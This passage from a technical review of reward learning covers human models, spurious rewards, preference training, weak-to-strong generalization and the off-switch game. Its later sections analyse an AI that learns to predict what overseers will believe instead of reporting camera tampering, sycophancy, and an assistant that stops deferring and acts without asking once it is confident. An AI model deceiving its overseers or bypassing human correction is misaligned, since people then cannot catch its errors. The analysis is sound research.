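Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate human model did not improve the pedagogic robot's guesses. They gave the robot the model that mixes teaching with doing the task, which fitted the demonstrations much better than either pure model.

They show with a small example that a better predictor can even make inferences worse. A person has one of two goals, A or B, and can take one of three actions. In nine observations, people with goal A chose the first action twice and the second once, while people with goal B chose the second action twice and the third four times. Two human models assign these probabilities:

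| Goal | Action | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | Second | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A | Third | 0 | 0 |
| B | First | 0 | 0 |
| B | Second | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | Third | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model is the better predictor. It makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as the second model does.

Suppose a robot sees only the actions and infers the goals, starting from equal belief in A and B. Under both models, the first action is taken only for goal A and the third only for goal B, so only the three observations of the second action matter. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 every time, so the probability it assigns to the three true goals is (1/2)³, or 1/8. Under the second model, B is twice as likely as A, which gives 1/3 × (2/3)², or 4/27. Since 4/27 is about 0.148 and 1/8 is 0.125, the second model is better at inferring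 goals, even though it is worse at predicting actions.

In this example, the first model exactly matches how often people with each goal chose each action. The robot's starting belief is wrong, however, because goal B was twice as common as goal A in the data. The second model overestimates how often people with goal B choose the second action, which happens to cancel that error. If the robot started with the correct belief, the second model would lose its advantage, scoring 16/125 (0.128) against the first model's 4/27 (about 0.148).

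Prediction and inference can also come apart when the starting belief is right. By Bayes' rule,

log P(goal | action) = log P(action | goal) + log P(goal) − log P(action).

Testing a model's predictions measures the first term on the right. The last term is the probability the model gives to an action when the goal is unknown. If a model gets better at predicting behaviour that doesn't depend on the goal, both terms rise equally, so its inferences don't change. For example, a robot could learn that people tend to walk on the left of the pavement. It would then predict their footsteps more accurately, but its inferences about the grass would not improve.

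Designers could train a human model to infer goals instead of predicting behaviour. Milli and Dragan warn that this is much harder to compute, because every update has to account for every possible goal. It also requires examples in which the person's goal is already known.

### Learning people's biases from data

Another way to avoid wrong assumptions is to let a flexible model learn how people turn goals into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

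But behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, and Shah and colleagues give a short version of the proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a possible person who has that reward function but ignores it and behaves that way, so the behaviour is compatible with every reward function. More data about what the person does can't rule out any of those reward functions.

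Someone who always does what is best under a reward function behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst under its negative. A learner could therefore explain a competent person's choices perfectly and still conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this, because reversing both the goal and the competence makes the explanation hardly any more complicated.

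Some assumption about people is therefore unavoidable. Shah and colleagues tried to find out how little a learner could assume. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They simulated 12 demonstrators in random grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. Half of the 12 had Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned to predict a demonstrator's behaviour from a map and a reward function. The learner inferred an unknown reward by adjusting it until the network's predictions matched what the demonstrator did. For the version that assumes near-optimality, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and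 the rewards together.

With that first step, agents that used the inferred rewards earned about 85 per cent of the maximum, averaged over all the demonstrators. Without it, they earned between −4 and 3 per cent, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The network's own drawback was that it could only plan approximately. The table compares the learned model with fixed assumptions, including one paired with exact planning instead of a network.

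| How the learner models the demonstrator | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and near-optimal, exact planning | 98.1% | 71.9% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Fixed as optimal, network | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Fixed as Boltzmann-rational, network | 73.9% | 79.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning lost more than learning the biases gained. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom approximate planning lowered the result by about 11 points. The exact planner also did better with one of the biased demonstrators, one that gives in to nearby temptations, earning 96 per cent of the maximum against 91 per cent for the learned model. Across all the demonstrators, however, the learned model came out nearly 18 points ahead. The simple, exact model was therefore better when it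 was nearly true, but worse than the flexible model when it was badly wrong. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise that uses what psychologists already know about human biases and learns the rest. They also point out that all their demonstrators were simulated and that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

### Helping someone who is still learning

So far, the robot has watched first and acted later. An assistant that acts alongside a person also changes what they experience, so a wrong model can affect the behaviour it is meant to explain. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* using a row of slot machines, a standard problem in which a player must learn which machine pays best while playing. In each round, the person asks for a machine and the robot decides which one to play. The person sees whether it pays,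 but the robot sees only the requests.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person already knows which machine is best and sometimes requests the wrong one by mistake. Its natural policy is to play the machine she has requested most. But if she is still learning, a few unlucky results can discourage her from requesting the best machine. She then requests another one, the robot plays it, and she learns nothing more about the best one. The robot treats her repeated requests as independent evidence, although they all stem from the same few results. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot and the person can settle permanently on the wrong machine.

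A much weaker assumption is enough to prevent this: the person requests the machine with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot can then play the machine she has requested most often, except in increasingly rare rounds when it tries each of the machines. The pair will eventually make mistakes only rarely, however she makes her other requests.

The researchers then trained robots on different models of a learner and tested each robot with every kind of simulated learner, over 50 rounds with four machines. The table shows how many extra payouts the robot's help produced.

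| How the person really learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes "best so far" | Robot assumes near-optimal learning | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random requests | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Requests each machine as often as she thinks it is best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
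| Favours machines that might turn out well, with noise | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Near-optimal | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The "best so far" (epsilon-greedy) model helped all four learners who had room to improve, even though it was wrong about three of them. The robot that assumed near-optimal learning made things worse for every learner but one. Assuming that the person already knew the answer was usually harmful too. Learners who were already almost optimal gained nothing from help, because the trained robots were slightly imperfect.

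The players in the second row stay after a win and switch after a loss. They gained the most from a robot with the correct model, even though this is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. Their next request always reveals whether the last play won, so the robot can work out every result it didn't see. A less competent person can be easier to help if her behaviour carries more information. Similarly, short-sighted drivers revealed their goals better than far-sighted ones in Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations.

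Chan and colleagues don't explain why the "best so far" robot did so well with learners who followed other strategies. Plausibly, it did well because it assumes that people mostly request what has worked for them, which is roughly true of those learners too. But a learner who followed the "best so far" strategy did worse with every robot that assumed a different one. All of the learners were simple formulas, so the experiment can't show which of these models would suit real people.

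### Eight models of a Minecraft player

*AssistanceZero* compares human models in a much larger task. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The researchers built eight human models of three kinds. Two were reward-based models that learned through reinforcement learning to build the known plan as well as they could, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three were imitators, trained on recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The other three used a method called piKL, which searches for moves that make progress with the house but favours those an imitator would make.

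The researchers measured how well each model predicted real people's next actions, using cross entropy (lower is better). They also compared how quickly each model built houses on its own. The table shows both reward-based models and the best-predicting model of every other kind.

| Human model | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
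| Reward-based, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

A score of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15 per cent. The Boltzmann-like model typically gave it a probability of about one in 200,000. It also built far too quickly, completing 79 per cent of a house in the first three minutes, whereas real people completed 25 per cent.

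They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best. The imitator predicted slightly better than piKL but didn't produce the best assistants. Its small errors accumulated over a session, so it built much more slowly than a person.

A weakness of the cross-test is that six of the eight simulated partners came from the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with piKL was mostly tested with partners closely related to the one it trained with. The researchers also tested one of the piKL-trained assistants with 16 real people, who needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. But no real person tried an assistant trained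 with a reward-based model, so the ranking of human models is still based on simulations.

### Why crudeness is not what helps

The literal human and the Boltzmann-like builder are both crude models that learned nothing from recordings of people. They are also versions of the same idea, since Milli and Dragan's literal human follows the Boltzmann formula too. Yet the literal human made for the more robust robot in their study, while the Boltzmann-like builder produced one of the worst assistants in Minecraft.

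The two models differ in how narrowly they predict a person's behaviour. Under the literal model, she may take any good route, so seeing her take the pavement only doubles the odds that grass is forbidden. Under the pedagogic model, she would never take the pavement if grass were allowed, so a single trip makes the robot certain that it is forbidden. In Minecraft, the reward-based model makes the narrower predictions. Players have thousands of possible actions and many sensible orders in which to build a house, but the model assumes an efficient builder and assigns almost no probability to most of what real people do. An assistant trained with it is likely to read far too much into a pause or a detour.

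A crude model is therefore safer when it assumes less about the person, because an action it didn't predict then distorts the robot's beliefs only slightly. Adding detail is risky when it rules out things that people do. The piKL models are more elaborate than the reward-based ones, but they allow for ordinary human behaviour.

Adding random noise to a model of a person is not enough to keep it from assuming too much. The slot-machine robot that assumed the person already knew the answer also allowed for random requests, and it still did harm. The harm came from its assumption that her requests didn't depend on what she had seen, and no amount of noise in individual requests corrects that.

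### What a modest model gives up

An assistant that assumes less about a person also learns less about her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves a limit in one setting, where a robot assumes only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. The robot can do almost as well as she does by repeating her previous choice, but it can't learn more than which option is best. For example, someone who always orders tea fits the assumption whether she loves tea and hates coffee or likes them equally.

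If the robot instead assumes that her choices eventually follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, it can recover the value of every option, up to a constant added to them all. It needs those values to decide whether tea is worth an extra 1.5, but by making this stronger assumption it again risks using the wrong β.

A modest model can also make a robot slow to accept a correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which replies to Milli and Dragan's argument, shows that there is a limit to how far a single action can move a literal robot's belief. In the grass example, if the robot starts with a probability *b* that grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement, its new belief is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). If the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that grass is allowed, its probability that grass is forbidden rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so it still thinks that grass is probably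 allowed. The person has no clearer action available than keeping to the pavement, which a pedagogic robot would understand at once.

The paper's example is a building task in which the person and the robot each have one block left to place, and the person wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If the literal robot starts by giving the first shape a probability below one third, it will complete the second whatever the person does. If the person is teaching, the pedagogic robot builds the right shape regardless of its starting beliefs.

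The paper doesn't test what happens if the human isn't teaching, but we can work it out from the payoffs. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the first shape is the right one. With a literal human, the pedagogic robot earns 1.2 on average, because it misreads half of her moves when she wants the second shape, while the literal robot earns 1.6. With a teacher, the pedagogic robot earns the maximum of 2 and the literal robot still earns 1.6. These payoffs are in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem requires, so the two papers' results are consistent. The papers differ in whether they give more weight to responding to people who teach or to coping with people who don't.

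The simplest option is to have no model of the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that knows only its own possible actions and learns from results which to take after each human action. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant together earn at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a loss that becomes negligible per round. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, under a standard assumption in computer science. But this assistant has to see the true reward after every round, and that information is not available in reward learning. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular algorithm, so it still depends on an assumption about how the person behaves.

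## How much of the success is owed to the pretrained model?

Before anyone gives a chatbot feedback, it has already learned from its pretraining text how people explain things, solve problems and answer politely. Feedback may then do little more than select among behaviours the chatbot already has. If so, many errors in the human model would be harmless, because the human model contributes little to the result.

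The formula for RLHF under a KL limit makes this plausible. It only rescales the base policy's probabilities, so a response that the base policy would never write keeps a probability of zero. The rescaling depends on how high a response's score is, whatever the reason for the score. For example, if a base policy works carefully on 60 per cent of problems and guesses on the rest, a reward that favours careful answers only because they are longer will still make the model more careful.

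### Rewarding answers by coin flip

One way to measure the pretrained model's contribution is to remove the information from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program normally scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then replaced this checker with worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

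| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | It is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains an expression in a box | 13.8 |

The experiment shows that a large improvement after training is weak evidence that the reward was right. If rewards assigned by coin flip can produce most of the gain, a badly wrong model of a rater might too. But no person judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't test a model of a person directly.

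The result depended heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control. Developers could run the same control for human feedback by shuffling the raters' answers and checking how much of the improvement remains.

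### What the coin flips amplified

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it wrote code and 28 per cent of the time when it didn't. Training with any of the meaningless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 per cent or more. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's score by 15 points without training, by making it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points.

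Code explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and code answers had stayed 60.9 per cent accurate, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the score on MATH-500. They suggest that the incorrect reward also reinforced other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition, and that many wrong labels were close enough to the truth to reward mostly sound reasoning.

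It is harder to explain why rewarding answers by coin flip should favour code at all. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, a fair coin will on average reward six of the correct ones and penalise the other six, so the correct answers gain nothing overall.

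Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from pushing a word's probability far beyond a set limit, typically 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 2 per cent reaches its limit at 2.4 per cent, but a word at 90 per cent can't reach its limit, which would be 108 per cent. Rewards given by chance can therefore raise the probability of words the model already favours more freely than that of unlikely words, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

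*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. In its runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of words, and performance was often better without it. Shao and colleagues had also found that performance could rise or fall by chance without clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, performance stayed flat with simpler algorithms, as expected, but could move considerably in either direction with GRPO. On a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO also drifted towards whichever choice was already most likely under the starting policy. The bias towards existing behaviour therefore seems real, but its cause is still disputed.

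*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. It measures damage as the push towards correct answers that is lost when a coin flip decides the rewards, and shows that this loss shrinks as a model's accuracy rises above 50%. But by the paper's own formulas, the average loss equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have given, so on average random rewards don't push a model of any strength towards correct answers. The smaller loss could explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

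### Remembered answers and wrong labels that were right

Some of the improvement may come from memorisation rather than better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. A Llama model scored 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining. When the researchers repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains.

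The starting score was also too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when questions came in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the models back to their scores without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a good prompt does.

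Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned increasing probability to the MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text of questions and answers, which suggests that it was retrieving memorised answers. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one. In Qwen, this recovered many of the answers that the model had got right only after training, but it did not do so in Llama.

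Memorisation doesn't explain all of the success either. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning puzzles that neither Qwen nor Llama could complete from a partial question.

| Model and puzzles | Before training | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
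| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |

Both models could often solve the Operation puzzles given several attempts, and random rewards helped with these, though considerably less than correct rewards did. On unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, random rewards helped little or did harm, while correct rewards still worked. A model's ability to find a right answer in several attempts is therefore a useful guide to how much a poor reward can achieve.

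Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 per cent of the data and trained the same Qwen model on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 per cent lower than with clean labels, and no better than with a reward for format alone.

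Training on these wrong labels improved the model's first answer. But when the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer problems than it did before this training. Clean labels increased the number it could solve. The wrong labels had made the model more likely to give some answers it could already find and less likely to give others. Developers can look for this pattern by testing models with many attempts as well as one.

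### Preference training that rarely changes the ranking

Training on human preferences shows a similar dependence on the base policy. DPO, which fits a policy directly to comparisons, should teach a model to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained models did so, which they call ranking accuracy. Most models, including those trained with RLHF, scored below 60 per cent on common datasets.

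The low scores are partly due to length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer responses, which people often prefer, are less probable. But on one dataset, four well-known models scored only 53 or 54 per cent even after an adjustment for length. Perfect training would typically have brought three of them to 97 or 98 per cent.

The reason is that DPO starts from the base policy's ranking. With perfect training,

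new odds = base odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ),

where the odds are those of the preferred response over the rejected one, p is the share of raters who prefer it, and a smaller τ allows a bigger change. Suppose the base policy makes the preferred response 1,000 times less probable, 75 per cent of raters prefer it and τ is 0.1. The odds then rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which reverses the ranking. If the preferred response starts out ten trillion times less probable, the same factor is far too small. Such gaps are easily possible between long responses.

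Real training also stops well short of perfect. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. It has to fall to 0.41 to reverse the ranking in the example when the initial gap is 1,000, and to 0.05 when the gap is ten trillion. The loss can therefore fall a good deal without changing the ranking. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a small model on human preferences, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of its wrong rankings by the time it began to overfit.

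These models still wrote better responses. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's responses to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that moving far from the base policy damages abilities learned in pretraining. A model can improve without learning to rank its training pairs because it rarely writes either response in a pair. It only has to produce the better of its own responses more often.

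This finding is about the probabilities a policy assigns, not the scores of a reward model, which may rank the same pairs correctly. But it shows that a policy can satisfy users without having learned the raters' judgments. In that case, errors in the human model will have had only a limited effect on the policy.

### Errors that average out and errors that a model learns

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a checker gives the wrong reward 30 per cent of the time, at random. A correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3, so the correct answer earns more after enough attempts. Zhu and Kang cite work by Lv and colleagues in which models improved even with 40 per cent of rewards flipped at random.

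An error in the answer key is the same every time the model attempts the question. If the key gives 12 when the answer is 15, more attempts only teach the model to say 12. Other questions can correct the mistake if one method has to work for all of them. Suppose a key has 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong for unrelated reasons. The correct method earns 700 points, and the only way to earn more is to memorise individual mistakes. But if all 300 are wrong because the author forgot to convert units, a model can earn 1,000 points by making the same mistake on those questions. A more capable model will find this pattern more easily.

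Human mistakes tend to follow patterns. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset that teaches models to turn questions into database queries. Training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on corrected ones. On mathematics problems with half the labels wrong, they also tested algorithms designed to cope with noisy rewards, and none did noticeably better than plain GRPO. Some of these methods assume that errors are independent and occur at a known rate, but in practice errors depend on the question.

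Even unrelated errors don't average out if a model memorises them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers in their training data with wrong ones. Llama did worse on new mathematics problems once half the answers were wrong, but its training reward rose almost as fast as with correct answers, apparently because it was learning the wrong answers one by one.

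A reward that levelled off early in training was a warning sign of weaker generalisation. With only eight training problems, a Qwen mathematics model kept improving for 302 steps before its reward levelled off, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. A Llama model's reward levelled off after 55 steps, and its score rose by 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues could predict before training which models would learn something general by checking whether their reasoning supported their final answers, but not by measuring how varied those answers were.

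They then changed how the Llama model was prepared, which gives the most direct evidence that pretraining matters. They gave a base model further pretraining on mathematics, along with examples of worked reasoning. It could then learn from scarce data, wrong labels and rewards based on its own outputs, none of which had worked before. The worked reasoning was essential, and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect.

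### Weak supervisors and strong students

If a pretrained model already understands a task, a supervisor who understands it less well may still be able to point it in the right direction. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success was

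performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the large model's score with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term to the training loss that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. Results were particularly poor for reward modelling, which meant predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's responses, and even the best method closed less than half of the gap. Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, and Burns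 and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The small model failed on particular kinds of example rather than at random, so averaging out its mistakes can't be the whole reason the students did better. Burns and colleagues think that the large model already had good internal representations of the tasks and that the labels only had to bring them out. The assumption that the labels were correct was false, and the student succeeded because it failed to learn some of the errors.

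A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly gains nothing. The paper also finds that the supervisor's own accuracy limits the student, and warns that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels, which can undo this kind of success.

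### The truth, or what people will say

A capable learner trained on human labels can learn either the truth that people were trying to report or how to predict what people will say. Both fit the labels equally well wherever the labels are correct.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, set out this problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has really happened. The AI's internal state may contain information about the tampering even though the footage doesn't reveal it. ARC wants to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about what really happened.

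People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. This training could produce a direct translator, which reads the facts from the AI's internal state and puts them into words, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers until the cameras mislead people.

Suppose people label 1,000 examples and mislabel 20 because of misleading camera footage. The direct translator matches 980 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the labellers discard those 20 examples, the two tie, and the outcome depends on which is easier for training to find. Random slips by the labellers don't favour either one. Patterned errors reward the learner for modelling people instead of the world, which is the wrong thing to learn even if its model of people is perfectly accurate.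 They therefore do more harm than the same number of random slips.

ARC invited proposals for training that would produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary a lot, on the theory that a human simulator would keep giving the same cautious answer about things no one can see. In *ELK prize results*, ARC objects that a simulator could also vary its answers, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. If simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating, this method is also simpler and faster than translating.

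John Wentworth argues for optimism in *Alignment By Default*. If a powerful model has to predict a world full of people, it may form a compact concept of what people value, because that concept makes prediction more efficient. Later training with imperfect labels might then select this concept, since it already exists and fits the labels fairly well. Wentworth gives about a 10 per cent chance that AI turns out aligned in this way if development continues as it is, but considers this more likely to work than many elaborate proposals, including versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

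A model trained on human writing is also likely to learn what people will say, since that writing contains their misconceptions as well as their knowledge. The model may therefore already have concepts of both what is true and what people will say, and the second fits human labels better wherever people are wrong. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could be one result.

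The evidence on larger models is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from meaningless rewards, perhaps because they had less knowledge to bring out. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did better than their supervisors, which suggests that they learned some of what the labels were meant to capture. But they faced an unusually easy version of the problem. A large model has little reason to learn how a GPT-2-level model makes mistakes, whereas future models will probably know human behaviour very well. The students had also seen many examples of people doing these tasks competently during pretraining, and no such examples exist for tasks beyond human ability.

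A fairer test would use labels from people who share a known misconception. Researchers could train models of increasing size on those labels, then ask them new questions where the misconception and the truth lead to different answers. If larger models repeat the misconception more often, pretraining is helping them predict the labellers, and the success seen on easier questions won't carry over.

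## Does more evidence expose a wrong model of the person or entrench it?

Bayes' rule compares a learner's hypotheses only with one another. If one of them is true, enough evidence will usually favour it. If they are all false, the learner becomes just as certain of whichever one predicts best.

Suppose an office worker likes tea and coffee equally and picks up whichever cup is nearer. The tea is nearer on 70 per cent of mornings. An assistant that ignores where the cups stand considers two hypotheses. If she is indifferent, it expects her to take tea half the time, and if she prefers tea, it expects her to take it 80 per cent of the time. On average, each morning then favours a preference for tea by

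0.7 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.0541 nats,

where a nat is the amount of evidence that multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If the assistant starts from even odds, after 20 mornings it will typically believe by about 3 to 1 that she prefers tea. After 400 mornings, the odds are about 2.5 billion to 1.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when none of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is true, its belief concentrates on those whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour in KL divergence. Halbert White proved a matching result in 1982 for learners that pick the single best-fitting hypothesis. Closeness here depends on predicted behaviour, not goals. The assistant gave the right goal a starting probability of a half but rejected it because its list of hypotheses paired that goal with a wrong account of how she picks up cups.

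The same 400 mornings also contain strong evidence that the learner's model is wrong. It predicts that a woman who prefers tea would take it about 320 times, give or take 8, but this woman took it about 280 times. After 20 mornings she would have taken about 14 cups against a predicted 16, a gap too small to notice. More evidence therefore entrenches the error in the learner but makes it easier to see for anyone who checks the predictions against what happened, a check that Bayes' rule doesn't include.

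### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

False certainty is especially dangerous in assistance games, where the machine's uncertainty is meant to keep it under human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options: act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. If she is rational, she approves the action only when it is good for her, so letting her decide never makes the expected result worse. It makes the expected result better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

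Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves. The bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

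People also give wrong answers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out how much that matters when the robot's belief follows a normal distribution:

incentive to defer = σ² × (how closely her approval tracks the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about the action's value. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if her decisions were unrelated to that value. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, but the chance that she overrules it by mistake does not, so an incentive that began positive can turn negative.

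The table extends the hotel example. Rob's average estimate stays at 10 while its belief narrows, and Alice sometimes gives the opposite of the answer she means.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Value of booking now | Value of asking if Alice never errs | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −1 to 21 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.2% |
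| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

This is reasonable if the narrow belief is correct. But suppose Rob has settled on the nearest wrong hypothesis and Alice would hate the hotel. If Rob thinks there is even a small chance that she will misspeak, it books without asking, and she never gets to point out the mistake.

In Neth's version, Rob believes the value of booking the hotel lies between −10 and 90, and Rob stops asking Alice once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to listen to her if it could then decide for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the reward exactly. If people's answers can mislead, deference depends on the machine's prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

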